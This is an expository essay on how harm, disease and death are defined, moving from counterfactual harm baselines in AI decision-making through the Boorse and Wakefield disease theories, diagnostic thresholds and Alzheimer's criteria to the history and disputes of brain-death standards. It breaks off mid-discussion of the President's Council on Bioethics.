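More recent work has exposed another problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways to deal with latent tuberculosis, a form of the infection that may later become active:

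| Option | What happens to patients |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

They rank the outcomes from worst to best as death, extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, cure with side effects, and cure without them. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds would do worse on weak antibiotics than untreated. So a hospital that switched whenever a new treatment would help at least as many patients as it harmed could end up with one that leaves most patients worse off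 than no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer an "interventionist" definition, on which a treatment is harmful if its average outcome is worse than that of the standard treatment. If the six outcomes score from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, so none is more harmful than another. Each option gets a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. But this definition also scores the two treatments with equal recovery rates the same, so it can't explain why doctors prefer the one that kills nobody.

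The circle is a weaker objection to Richens and colleagues than it may appear, because it arises only when the hospital changes the baseline at each step and counts how many patients do worse, ignoring how much worse they do. With one fixed default, their formula also gives every treatment a single score, and ranking treatments by that score cannot produce a circle.

Other AI researchers build the comparison into their definitions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate as the share of people who would do worse under an action than under an alternative, even though the action works better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to a baseline decision and proves that an AI's observed behaviour puts limits on how much harm it can expect its decisions to cause. This could help people check what an AI knows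 about harm, but they would have to specify the baseline first.

Broader schemes for classifying AI harms often don't specify a baseline for comparison. *AI Harmonics* (2025) defines an AI harm as consequential damage to people, organisations, society or the environment from the use or misuse of AI. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, found no agreed list of harms and built their own from several ethical theories, accounting for how long a harm lasts and whether it is reversible. Such lists help people record incidents, but people still need a baseline to decide what counts as damage when every available option would have hurt somebody.

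### Which parts are predictions and which are choices

We can forecast what is likely to happen under each option and, if we know enough about causes, who would have done better under another. But a forecast can't determine which option or level of well-being to use as the baseline. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor can either prescribe a drug that keeps a patient stable or perform an operation that will cure or kill her. Suppose full health scores 1, life on the drug 0.5 and death 0, and the operation has a 10 per cent chance of killing her.

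If the default is full health, the drug causes a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of 0.1, so a machine that minimises harm will choose the operation. If the patient has lived on the drug for years and her present condition is the default, the same medical forecast gives no harm for the drug and an expected harm of 0.05 for the operation, so the machine will choose the drug.

Someone also has to decide which alternatives to consider. In another of their examples, a driverless car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer had given the car only one other option, hitting the stationary car, which would have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. Predicting whether he would have succeeded does not settle whether to judge the manufacturer against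 an option it left out of the car's design.

The well-being scores are also a choice. A patient who hates the drug's side effects might score life on it 0.2 instead of 0.5. For tuberculosis, if we count only whether patients live or die, the two antibiotics tie and leaving the patient untreated ranks last. Beckers and colleagues note that we may even use someone else's scores, as when we ask whether a parent harms a child by refusing her ice cream.

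Richens and colleagues describe two cases that a machine could not tell apart from their causal structure and scores alone. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing two. In the other, Bob's captor is about to torture him to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. In both, Alice does something bad to Bob that prevents something worse, and the causal structure and scores are the same. Yet many people think that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. Richens and colleagues get both answers by ignoring the prevented theft and counting the prevented torture.

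Finally, somebody has to set λ, the weight of harm against benefit. Suppose Treatment 2 is the only one available, and harm means doing worse than with no treatment. Its score is 0.8 − 0.1λ, while no treatment scores 0.5, so the machine will give the drug if λ is below 3 and withhold it if λ is above 3. Withholding it leads to thirty more deaths in every hundred patients but avoids killing ten who would have recovered without it. Two doctors who agree on every fact about the drug will still make different decisions if one sets λ at 2 and the other sets it at 4.

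## Disease: biological fact or value judgment

Doctors usually have to agree that a patient has something to treat before they compare the harms of two treatments. If they call the condition a disease, the patient may get sick leave, insurance coverage for a drug, or a stigma. Naturalists think that whether something is a disease is a value-free question of biology, while normativists think that calling it a disease involves a value judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* calls normativists "constructivists" and describes them as holding that disputed cases reveal conflicts between the values of different social groups, not ignorance of the facts.

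### Boorse's biostatistical theory

The American philosopher Christopher Boorse developed the most influential naturalist account. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, builds his definition in four steps:

1. **Reference class:** a natural class of organisms with the same functional design, specifically an age group of one sex of a species.
2. **Normal function:** a part or process has a normal function if it makes a statistically typical contribution, within the reference class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
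3. **Health:** every internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
4. **Disease:** a type of internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

Type 1 diabetes is clearly a disease under this definition. In people of every age and both sexes, the pancreas typically makes insulin, which the body needs to use sugar, and a diabetic's pancreas makes far too little. She still has the disease if daily injections keep her well, because her own body still can't make enough insulin. A sailor with scurvy, by contrast, no longer has anything wrong with him once he eats enough fruit, because human bodies don't make vitamin C. The definition also explains why haemophilia is a disease but the inability to regrow a leg is not, since human blood typically clots and human legs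 don't typically grow back.

On this account, whether a condition is a disease doesn't depend on whether anyone minds it. Cowpox could save a person's life during a smallpox epidemic, but it was still a disease. Being short may make someone's life worse than a mild allergy would, but it isn't a disease unless some function is far below average.

Boorse admits that biologists' interests partly determine which goals they use to define functions, since an animal's behaviour may help the animal, its genes and its species all at once. He picks individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to use them. Once we have fixed the goals, he argues, we can observe what each organ contributes to them.

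### Comparing people with the right group

Boorse needs reference classes, the groups within which people are compared, because a testosterone level that is healthy in a man can be a sign of disease in a woman. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asks what makes age and sex the right ways to group people. If we compared heavy drinkers only with other heavy drinkers, their damaged livers would count as normal. Boorse can't reject this group on the grounds that its members are ill, since his theory has to explain what being ill means. Requiring groups to be natural and uniform doesn't solve the problem, because people with Down's syndrome also share a genetic cause and recognisable features.

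Kingma's test case is homosexuality. Boorse classifies it as a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function, though he denies that this makes it bad or shows that anyone should treat it. Kingma imagines a rival theory that also groups people by sexual orientation, so that a gay man who functions as gay men typically do is healthy. She argues that no biological fact shows which theory is correct, so the choice between them may reflect ideas about normal attraction.

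Boorse replies that he is describing a concept medicine already has, and that the rival concepts exist "only in the minds of philosophers". Choosing wood over concrete for a house is a value judgment, he says, but that doesn't make wood an evaluative concept. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) also defends naturalists against the charge that their theories use personal or cultural values to separate health from disease.

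The reply works only if doctors use Boorse's groups. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (Binney, 2022) shows that they don't when diagnosing osteoporosis, a common disease that weakens the bones. Doctors diagnose it from a T-score, which compares a patient's bone density with the average for young women. In 1994, the World Health Organization (WHO) set the threshold at 2.5 standard deviations below that average. If bone density follows the usual bell curve, fewer than one young woman in a hundred falls below this threshold, but about 30 per cent of women past the menopause do. A woman of 75 could therefore have osteoporosis by the WHO's definition but be healthy by Boorse's, because her bones are typical for her age.

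The WHO later applied a similar standard to men, and since 2007 its reference group for men of 50 and over has been white women in their twenties. This makes sense because doctors want to predict fractures, and men and women with the same measured bone density have about the same risk of breaking a bone. Many doctors think that people with the same risk should get the same diagnosis.

Boorse has a possible answer about the older women, which is that young adults would be the right standard for everyone if biologists discovered that old age isn't a separate stage in the human design. He concedes that menopause would then become a disease, which doctors don't seem ready to accept. The answer also wouldn't justify comparing men with women. Researchers can measure how often bones break at each density, but those measurements don't determine how high the risk must be before an old woman has a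 disease rather than just old bones.

### How far below average is too far

Most bodily functions vary by degree, so Boorse also has to draw a line between low-normal and diseased. He accepts that it "can only be conventionally chosen", but thinks the choice rarely matters because most diseases leave some function far below average. That is true of type 1 diabetes but not of low bone density.

A statistical line also creates a problem with common diseases. If only the lowest 2 per cent of an age group count as abnormal, it seems no more than 2 per cent could have tooth decay. Boorse answers that every part has to work normally at its own place in the body. Nearly everyone has a cavity somewhere, but any particular spot on a tooth is usually sound, so each cavity is abnormal. For damage that affects everyone in the same place, such as lungs irritated by polluted air, he suggests adding a clause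 that counts any limitation caused by the environment as disease.

Neither answer covers decline that comes from within the body and affects everybody, such as the thickening of arteries in old age. This isn't a disease on Boorse's definition, although some medical textbooks treat it as one. He regards the conflict as an anomaly that needs more work.

*Preclinical Disease or Risk Factor?* describes a fix proposed by the philosopher Peter Schwartz, who would consider both how common a level of function is and how bad its consequences are. A level of function found in 20 per cent of people could then be a disease if it often had serious consequences. This handles common diseases better, but somebody must still decide which consequences matter and how likely they have to be.

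### Starting from what is bad for people

H. Tristram Engelhardt, one of the normativists Boorse was answering, held that calling something a disease involves "a commitment to medical intervention". He thought conditions were called diseases for quite different reasons: rabies because it is unpleasant and fatal, shingles because it hurts, and vitiligo, which removes the colour from patches of skin, because people find it ugly. Boorse replies that in each case some part of the body fails to perform its function. Patches of skin with vitiligo, for instance, have lost the pigment that absorbs ultraviolet light. He adds that doctors prescribe contraceptives without thinking fertility is a disease, and recognise many diseases they can't treat.

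Lennart Nordenfelt starts from the whole person. *Health, consciousness, and the evolution of subjects* explains that he understands health as the ability to achieve one's vital goals. He objected that Boorse's theory makes everyone ill, since we all have at least one dead or faulty cell. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024), Boorse repeats his answer that nobody is completely free of pathology, but we aren't all ill. In his sense, a person is ill only if they have a disease serious enough to be somewhat incapacitating.

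Part of this disagreement is about words. Boorse points out that pathologists who examine lungs after death find emphysema, a kind of damage to the air spaces, in perhaps half the population. In a national survey, 18 people in a thousand said they had been told at some point that they had it. A pathologist and a doctor who treats patients can each use their own figure without being wrong about anyone's lungs. But Nordenfelt and Boorse would still disagree about which concept should guide medicine, which depends partly on what medicine is for.

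Normativists have trouble with conditions that people dislike but doctors don't consider diseases. In 2002, the philosopher Rachel Cooper proposed that a disease is a condition that is bad to have, that makes the person who has it unlucky, and that medicine could potentially treat. The second requirement excludes the need for sleep, because people aren't unlucky to have a need that everyone shares. But an unwanted pregnancy seems to meet all three requirements, even though no medical textbook lists it as a disease.

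A worse problem is that people in power may dislike the wrong things. *Out of DSM* describes drapetomania, a nineteenth-century diagnosis for slaves who tended to run away. If a society's values determine what is a disease, it is hard to see how the doctors who made this diagnosis were mistaken. Normativists can reply that a disease has to be bad for the person who has it, and that running away was bad only for the owner. This is a good answer, but a slave owner would have said that slaves were better off with him, and the normativist then has to argue that the owner's values were wrong. A naturalist can say more simply that nothing in the runaway's body or mind had failed to work. But Boorse's own naturalist theory makes homosexuality a disease, so naturalism doesn't always protect unpopular groups either.

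### Wakefield's two conditions

Jerome Wakefield tries to avoid both problems by requiring that a disorder be a harmful dysfunction. Something in the person must fail to do what it evolved to do, and this failure must harm the person by the standards of their society. Drapetomania does not meet the first condition. As *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains, that condition keeps doctors from treating socially disapproved behaviour as a disorder, and the second keeps them from diagnosing people whose biological quirks do them no harm.

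Boorse argues that the second condition excludes too much. About 10 per cent of people have a fungal infection of the foot at any time, and many don't know it, but dermatology textbooks call it a disease. Wakefield replies that a person can have a diseased part without having a medical disorder. Boorse finds no such distinction in medical writing, where anyone with a diseased lung is said to have a lung disease.

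Wakefield has also defended a looser condition, under which the dysfunction only has to be of a type that usually causes harm. This lets him say that a tumour is a disorder even if surgeons remove it before it harms the patient. A critical commentary, *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder*, objects that if mild harm is enough, the theory loses much of its original advantage of excluding harmless dysfunctions.

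Wakefield's appeal to society's standards raises a different problem. *What are Mental Disorders?* notes that, on his theory, how much suffering counts as too much varies between periods and cultures. Wakefield has defended the idea that homosexuality might be a dysfunction but not a disorder, because "evolving social values" no longer treat it as harmful. On this view, if homosexuality is a dysfunction, it was a disorder when most people thought it harmful. Anyone who thinks the old diagnosis was always wrong will reject this. Wakefield could appeal to real harm instead of what people consider harmful, but he would then need to choose among rival theories of harm and decide whether suffering caused by other people's hostility counts.

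Participants in these debates mostly test definitions against accepted cases. Lemoine describes how each side also looks for cases that its opponents' definitions misclassify. This method works poorly when people disagree about which cases to accept, as they do about homosexuality. Schwartz (2014) therefore recommends treating a definition of disease as a proposal for how to use the word. Medical associations have made such proposals for decades.

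### The vote on homosexuality

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which American psychiatrists use to diagnose patients. Its first edition, in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". Gay and lesbian activists blamed psychiatrists for much of the stigma they faced, and disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971.

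The protests led to a debate among psychiatrists about what a mental disorder is. According to *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, the APA's committee on diagnoses concluded that mental disorders regularly cause distress or come with general impairment in social functioning, and that homosexuality by itself did neither. On 15 December 1973 the APA's trustees voted to remove it from the manual. Some psychoanalysts objected, and in 1974 the association put the decision to its members. About 10,000 voted, and 58 per cent supported the trustees, as *The weight of harm* reports. The APA still kept a diagnosis for people whose attraction to their own sex distressed them, and dropped the last version of it only in 1987.

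Evidence could settle some of this dispute. Many psychiatrists had met only gay people who came to them for help, so research on people who weren't patients could show whether homosexuality regularly went with distress or impairment, and how much of any distress came from discrimination. Evidence that homosexual activity was common was less relevant than it looked, because disorders can be common too, as short-sightedness and tooth decay are. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality from the class of psychiatric disorders* lists Alfred Kinsey's finding that 37 per cent of men had engaged in some homosexual activity, which suggested that it might be a normal variation.

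No study could show that distress and impairment were the right test of disease. A psychiatrist who accepted every finding could still insist, as Boorse does, that a condition which interferes with reproduction is a disease even in someone who is perfectly happy. The members could vote on which test their manual would use, but the vote couldn't change how distressed gay people were. The choice had serious consequences, because a diagnosis gave doctors a reason to try to "cure" people who had nothing else wrong with them.

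### Thirty-one million new patients

In November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published a guideline that lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. The first number is the pressure in the arteries when the heart beats, and the second is the pressure between beats. Under the new guideline, a person with a reading of 134/82 had high blood pressure, even though their arteries had not changed.

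| US adults | Older guideline (2003) | 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Have high blood pressure | 31.9% | 45.6% |
| Should take medication for it | 34.3% | 36.2% |

These estimates by Paul Muntner and colleagues, which *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline on Chinese adults* cites, come from a national health survey. Carey and colleagues (2018), in *Prevention and Control of Hypertension*, put the new total at 103.3 million people, which implies about 31 million more than before. The number who should take medication rose much less, because the guideline recommended only changes in diet and habits for most of the newly diagnosed. (The older guideline already recommended drugs for some people below its own threshold, such as diabetics, which is why its second figure is higher than its first.)

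Trials can show how many strokes and heart attacks would be prevented by lowering blood pressure to a given level, and how many patients would suffer side effects. But the risk rises gradually with pressure, so the results don't show where disease begins. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many people should live with a diagnosis, and perhaps take tablets for life, to prevent one stroke.

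*How to Draw the Line Between Health and Disease?* argues that such cases aren't a problem for naturalists, because blood pressure is only an indicator of how well the heart, blood vessels and tissues are working, not a function itself. Being able to move the threshold for high blood pressure therefore doesn't show that the line between function and dysfunction can move too. This is a fair defence of Boorse's theory, but it means that many people with high blood pressure have a risk of disease rather than a disease.

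The American Heart Association's *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (2025) replaced the 2017 one. It left the target for most patients unchanged, according to the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025), but recommends that doctors use a set of equations to estimate a patient's overall risk when deciding on treatment. This makes the decision depend less on a single reading, but somebody still has to choose the level of risk at which treatment should start.

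### When obesity is a disease

Doctors have usually diagnosed obesity from the body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. A BMI of 30 or more counts as obese. BMI can't distinguish fat from muscle or show whether the fat is doing damage. In 2025, a commission of 56 experts for *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* proposed diagnosing obesity in two stages.

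In the first stage, doctors confirm that the person has too much body fat. According to *Unpacking adiposity*, they can measure the fat directly, combine the BMI with one other measurement, such as the waist, or use two such measurements without the BMI. In the second stage, they look for damage. People have "clinical obesity", which the commission regards as a chronic disease, if the fat impairs their organs or tissues or substantially limits their daily activities. Otherwise they have "preclinical obesity".

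Suppose two women with obesity have the same weight, height and body fat. One gets breathless on the stairs because of her weight, and the other feels fine and has normal test results. Only the first has clinical obesity. This distinction is close to Boorse's theory, because the disease begins when some part of the body stops working properly.

The commission also meant its new categories to improve treatment and reduce stigma, according to *Preclinical and clinical obesity*, a study that tested them. The study notes that people have long argued about whether obesity in itself is a disease. *Beyond Obesity* points out one disputed decision: the commission treated type 2 diabetes as a separate disease and left it off the list of conditions that qualify a person for clinical obesity. A heavy man whose only health problem is type 2 diabetes might therefore not qualify, even if losing weight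 would help him more than it would help many people who do.

Classifications can also differ between systems. *Divergent Obesity Classification Between the Edmonton Obesity Staging System and the Lancet Commission Model* compares the commission's categories with an older scheme that grades obesity by severity. The researchers placed people in the clinical group if they met any one of the commission's criteria.

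Several of these disagreements are open to research. Doctors can study whether excess fat caused a patient's breathlessness, how often people with preclinical obesity go on to develop organ damage, and whether the new labels reduce stigma. Research could also improve the waist-size cut-offs, whose basis *Understanding Obesity as a Multisystem Disease* finds unclear. But suppose 60 per cent of people with preclinical obesity developed organ damage within twenty years. Some doctors would conclude that these people had been ill all along, others that they had only been at high risk, and an insurer that pays only for disease would have to choose between the two views.

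### Alzheimer's disease without symptoms

Terman (2026) recounts in *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease* that for much of the twentieth century, doctors understood Alzheimer's disease as a form of dementia with a typical course. They can now detect amyloid and tau, two proteins linked to the disease, years before a person has memory problems. Researchers disagree about whether someone who tests positive for these proteins but has no symptoms already has Alzheimer's.

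In 2024, a workgroup of the Alzheimer's Association led by Clifford Jack took the position that Alzheimer's disease should be defined by its biology and not by its symptoms. Jack (2025) explains this principle in *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease*. Under these criteria, one abnormal result on certain tests is enough for a diagnosis. *Exosomal Non-Coding RNAs as Potential Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease* lists the tests as brain scans for amyloid, tests of spinal fluid, and blood tests for a form of tau, if the blood test is at least 90 per cent accurate.

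The International Working Group, another panel of specialists, disagreed in the same year and requires symptoms as well. *The Risks of Clinical Expression of Alzheimer's Disease* describes the group's alternative, which sorts people with abnormal results but no symptoms into "asymptomatic at-risk" and "presymptomatic". According to *A how-to guide for a precision medicine approach to the diagnosis and treatment of Alzheimer's disease*, one of the group's reasons is to avoid giving a devastating diagnosis to someone who may never become ill.

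The two groups agree on more than their definitions suggest. Sperling (2026), in *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms*, defends the workgroup's definition but accepts that some people with abnormal results will die without declining. The workgroup also recommends against testing people without symptoms, or telling them their results, outside research. *Provider and patient perspectives on the diagnosis and treatment of Alzheimer's disease* confirms that both groups think doctors should at present diagnose the disease only in people who have symptoms. So the argument over people without symptoms looks largely like a metalinguistic negotiation, in which each side uses "Alzheimer's disease" the way it wants others to use it.

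Each side has something to gain from how it uses the term. Sperling argues that treatments may work best before symptoms appear, because the brain is already substantially damaged by the time they do, and that researchers need to recognise an early stage of the disease to develop such treatments. The International Working Group gives more weight to how the diagnosis would affect a healthy person. Boorse's theory doesn't clearly favour either side. Amyloid and tau may interfere with brain cells long before anyone notices, which would suggest disease, but *Preclinical Disease or Risk Factor?* points out that these changes are so widespread in old people that Boorse's statistical test may count them as normal.

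Long studies can show what proportion of people with each test result develop dementia, and how soon. If nearly everyone with abnormal results did so within a few years, the International Working Group would have much less reason to worry about false alarms. If most never did, it would be harder to justify telling them that they had the disease. Even then, the groups would disagree about some cases. Suppose a woman has abnormal results at 70 and dies of a heart attack at 80 with her memory intact. The workgroup would say that she had Alzheimer's disease for at least ten years, while the International Working Group would say that she was only at risk of it. A drug that prevented dementia in people with abnormal results but intact memories would give both groups a reason to test healthy people, but they could still disagree about whether it had treated a disease or prevented one.

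## Brain death: a line fixed by policy

The two groups of Alzheimer's specialists would disagree about whether the woman who died at 80 had the disease, but they would agree that she was dead. Her heart, breathing and brain had all stopped for good. For centuries people judged death by feeling for a pulse, listening for breath and checking the pupils. They sometimes made mistakes, and in the eighteenth century the fear of premature burial led to coffins with speaking tubes. Better instruments, such as the stethoscope, largely ended that fear, as the US President's Commission's *Defining Death* (1981) recounts. Congress had asked the Commission to study how the law should define death because the ventilator had created a problem that better instruments couldn't solve.

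### When heart and brain came apart

Breathing depends on the brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, which signals the chest muscles to draw in air. The heart can beat without signals from the brain, but it needs the oxygen that breathing supplies. Before ventilators, a patient whose brainstem failed would stop breathing, and the heart would soon stop too. If the heart failed first, the brain failed within minutes. People didn't have to decide which of these failures was death, because each brought on the others.

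A ventilator pushes air into the lungs whether or not the brain sends signals. After a severe head injury, the brain may swell until blood can no longer flow through it, and after 10 to 15 minutes without blood the whole brain stops working. If the patient is on a ventilator, the heart can keep beating, the skin stays warm, and the chest rises and falls.

Doctors also began to save patients with a different injury. Thought and feeling depend mainly on the upper brain, which is more fragile than the brainstem. Four to six minutes without blood typically damage the upper brain's outer layer permanently, but the brainstem may keep working. Some of these patients enter a vegetative state, in which they can often breathe and swallow and appear to be awake, but show no sign of awareness. Karen Quinlan, an American patient, was still breathing without help five years after doctors removed her ventilator.

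### The Harvard committee

Early in 1968, Henry Beecher persuaded the dean of Harvard Medical School to set up a committee on the definition of death. Surgeons had just begun to transplant hearts, and the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018) recalls that people were asking whether the donors were already dead or whether removing their hearts killed them. The committee had 13 members: ten medical doctors, a lawyer, a theologian and a historian of science. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), proposed that doctors declare a patient dead if they find:

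1. no awareness of anything and no response, even to intense pain;
2. no movement during at least an hour of observation, and no attempt to breathe when the ventilator is off for three minutes;
3. no reflexes, so that the pupils, for example, stay wide in bright light;
4. a flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), if the equipment is available.

Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out a very low body temperature and drugs such as barbiturates, because either can make a working brain appear to have stopped.

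The committee gave two reasons for needing a new definition of death. The first was that patients who had permanently lost their mental faculties were a great burden on their families, on hospitals and on people waiting for beds. The second was that the old definition could lead to controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

Neither reason is evidence that the patients were dead. A shortage of beds may be a good reason to stop treating someone, but it applies equally to patients who are plainly alive. The report's closest approach to an argument was the statement that an organ which will never work again is "for all practical purposes dead". That may be true of the organ, but a patient whose kidneys will never work again is not dead. Truog, a Harvard bioethicist, told the Harvard Gazette that the committee could reliably identify people who would never wake up, but that it isn't entirely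 intuitive to call them dead for that reason.

The committee also advised doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, they would be turning off the ventilator of someone still legally alive. The patient's condition would be the same either way, but the new definition changed the legal description of what the doctor did.

Courts had been firm about the old definition. In an Arkansas case, a car crash killed a man at once, and his wife lay unconscious for 17 days before she died. Someone argued in court that both had really died in the crash. In 1958, the state's supreme court refused to hear medical evidence for this because "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead". The Harvard committee nevertheless considered the matter "solely a medical issue", so it thought no new law was necessary unless doctors disagreed among themselves.

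### One Act with two standards

The President's Commission rejected that view. Inheritance, taxes, criminal charges and mourning depend on when someone dies, so the Commission thought the public should choose the general standard and leave doctors to choose the tests. It worked on the Uniform Determination of Death Act with associations of American lawyers and doctors, and with the body that drafts model laws for the states. Under the Act, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must use "accepted medical standards" to decide whether this has happened. According to the law professor Thaddeus Pope, 40 of 56 American jurisdictions have adopted the Act, and the rest have similar rules.

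The Commission argued that heartbeat and breathing had always been signs of life rather than life itself. They showed that the body was working as a whole, with its organs regulating one another. On this view, a ventilator hides the loss of that unity by producing the same signs artificially. The Commission compared the patient to a decapitated body that machines somehow kept from bleeding and supplied with air, which few people would call a living human being.

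The Commission considered the objection that other organs are as necessary as the brain. The body can't retain its fluids without skin, for example, or clear toxins from its blood without a liver. The Commission conceded that treating the brain as more central was arbitrary "in the sense of representing a choice", but thought the choice was justified because the brain regulates the other organs and its loss has immediate and devastating effects on the whole body. Yet the same report described the standard as resting on "biological facts of universal applicability". If choosing the brain requires reasons beyond the facts, other people may choose differently.

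### Other places to draw the line

Some people think a person is alive for as long as blood and air are moving through the body, whatever keeps them moving. The Commission found this view among some Orthodox Jews and Native Americans. The view keeps the sign of life that people have always used, and it spares families from having to believe that a warm body with a pulse is a corpse. But rabbis disagreed about it. David Bleich told the Commission that under Jewish law a person isn't dead until the blood has stopped moving, while Moses Tendler said that the complete loss of brain function is "physiological decapitation". The Commission objected to the view because machines might one day keep blood and air moving through a body in which almost everything else had stopped.

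British doctors concentrate on the brainstem. Without it a patient can neither breathe nor wake up, so they regard its destruction as a point of no return. The Commission thought this approach was closer to a prognosis, because someone who has passed the point of no return may still be dying. India also uses a brainstem standard. Mehta (2026) reported in *Centre Asks States To Ensure Uniform Brain Stem Death Certification Guidelines In* that the Indian government asked the states in October 2026 to make hospitals follow uniform rules, under which a board of four doctors tests an adult twice, six hours apart.

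Supporters of a "higher-brain" definition think that a person dies when the capacity for consciousness is permanently lost. This view fits well with psychological theories of personal identity and explains why many people would care little whether their bodies outlasted their minds. The Commission replied that philosophers don't agree about what makes someone a person, and that some definitions might count people with severe dementia as dead. Doctors also couldn't say exactly which parts of the brain produce consciousness. The Commission's most powerful objection was that, under a higher-brain definition, Quinlan would have been "just as dead as a corpse", and people could have buried her while she was breathing.

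| Patient | Circulation | Whole brain | Brainstem | Higher brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No brain function, heart beating on a ventilator | Alive | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Brainstem destroyed, some function left elsewhere in the brain | Alive | Alive | Dead | Dead if consciousness can't return |
| Permanently vegetative, breathing unaided | Alive | Alive | Alive | Dead |

The Commission chose the whole-brain standard partly because it was the cautious choice. Anyone dead by that standard is also dead by the brainstem and higher-brain standards, so only people who define death by the loss of circulation would object that doctors had declared it too soon.

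### Bodies that lasted for years

In 1981, doctors expected the heart of an adult without brain function to stop within about two to ten days, even with a ventilator. This seemed to confirm that the body had already stopped working as a system. In 1998, the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected cases in which the heart had kept beating much longer. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* counts 161 that lasted a week, 32 that lasted four weeks and seven that lasted more than six months. *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases* gives somewhat different figures, including 175 cases of at least a week and four of more than a year.

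The longest case began when a four-year-old boy lost all brain function from meningitis. His body kept functioning, mostly at home, with little more than a ventilator and a feeding tube, until his heart stopped when he was 24. Doctors then found no recognisable brain tissue in his skull. Other bodies in this condition have healed wounds, fought infections and maintained their temperature. Several pregnant women's bodies have carried a foetus for weeks or months until it could survive outside the womb.

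The rarity of these cases is weak evidence against Shewmon, because doctors usually turn off the ventilator soon after declaring death. A stronger objection is that many such bodies are unstable and need a great deal of care. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* also sets out Shewmon's answer to this, which is that a body needing less technical help than another living body must be at least as unified. Many conscious patients in intensive care need far more machinery than the boy did. If they are living organisms, it is hard to argue that his need for a ventilator meant he wasn't one.

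The Commission's claim that the brain holds the body together was partly a prediction, and that prediction was wrong. *Death, unity, and the brain* quotes a defender of the Commission who lists the brain's control of temperature, fluids, nutrition and breathing, and concludes that a body without that control is a collection of separate parts. But the liver, kidneys and hormones also regulate one another, and the boy's body evidently managed with the regulation that remained.

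### What the tests leave out

The Act requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but doctors don't test all of them. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* explains that the standard examination doesn't assess the hypothalamus, a region that helps control the body's hormones, temperature and water balance. The hypothalamus still works in some patients who pass every test for brain death.

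Faced with a similar problem, the Commission thought that activity in scattered brain cells didn't matter if it had no significance for the body as a whole. That reasoning justifies ignoring a few cells still producing electricity, but not the hypothalamus, because regulating the body's water is the kind of work that was supposed to make the brain special.

In 2023, four American medical societies issued a consensus guideline that allows doctors to declare death even if the hypothalamus is still releasing hormones. This makes medical practice more consistent but leaves it in conflict with the wording of the Act. The Uniform Law Commission, which had drafted the Act, was already revising it. The Commission's June draft of the *Determination of Death Act* (2023) offered two options. One kept the old wording about the entire brain, and the other replaced it with specific losses that doctors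 can test for, beginning with permanent coma. The drafters couldn't agree, and the Commission paused the project that September.

### Jahi McMath

In December 2013, 13-year-old Jahi McMath had an operation in Oakland, California, for a sleep disorder. Complications starved her brain of oxygen, and doctors declared her brain-dead. Her Christian parents believed she was alive because her heart was beating. They asked a court to stop the hospital from removing her ventilator, but the judge ruled that she was dead under California law. *Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice* describes how he then allowed the hospital to hand over her body, still on the ventilator, to the coroner. Her family took her to New Jersey, where the law let them treat her as alive. They cared for her in an apartment there until 2018, when her heart stopped and New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

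Shewmon came to believe that she had regained a minimal degree of consciousness. According to *When does life end?*, he thinks she was never brain-dead. He believes that blood flow too small to detect kept parts of her brain intact, and that these parts later partly recovered. Nobody has proved that she was conscious.

If Shewmon is right that the girl's brain later recovered, it had not irreversibly lost all its functions, so her case counts against the tests rather than the whole-brain definition. Pope thinks the doctors followed the guidelines correctly and that the guidelines were inadequate. The boy with meningitis is a much stronger case against the definition, because no better test would have found a working brain in him.

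### The President's Council tries again

By 2008, another American advisory body, the President's Council on Bioethics, had accepted much of Shewmon's evidence. It agreed that parts of a brain-dead body can go on working together. *Death pluralism* notes that it also rejected the assumption that the brain integrates the body. The council still thought that brain-dead patients were dead, so it needed another reason for counting them as dead.

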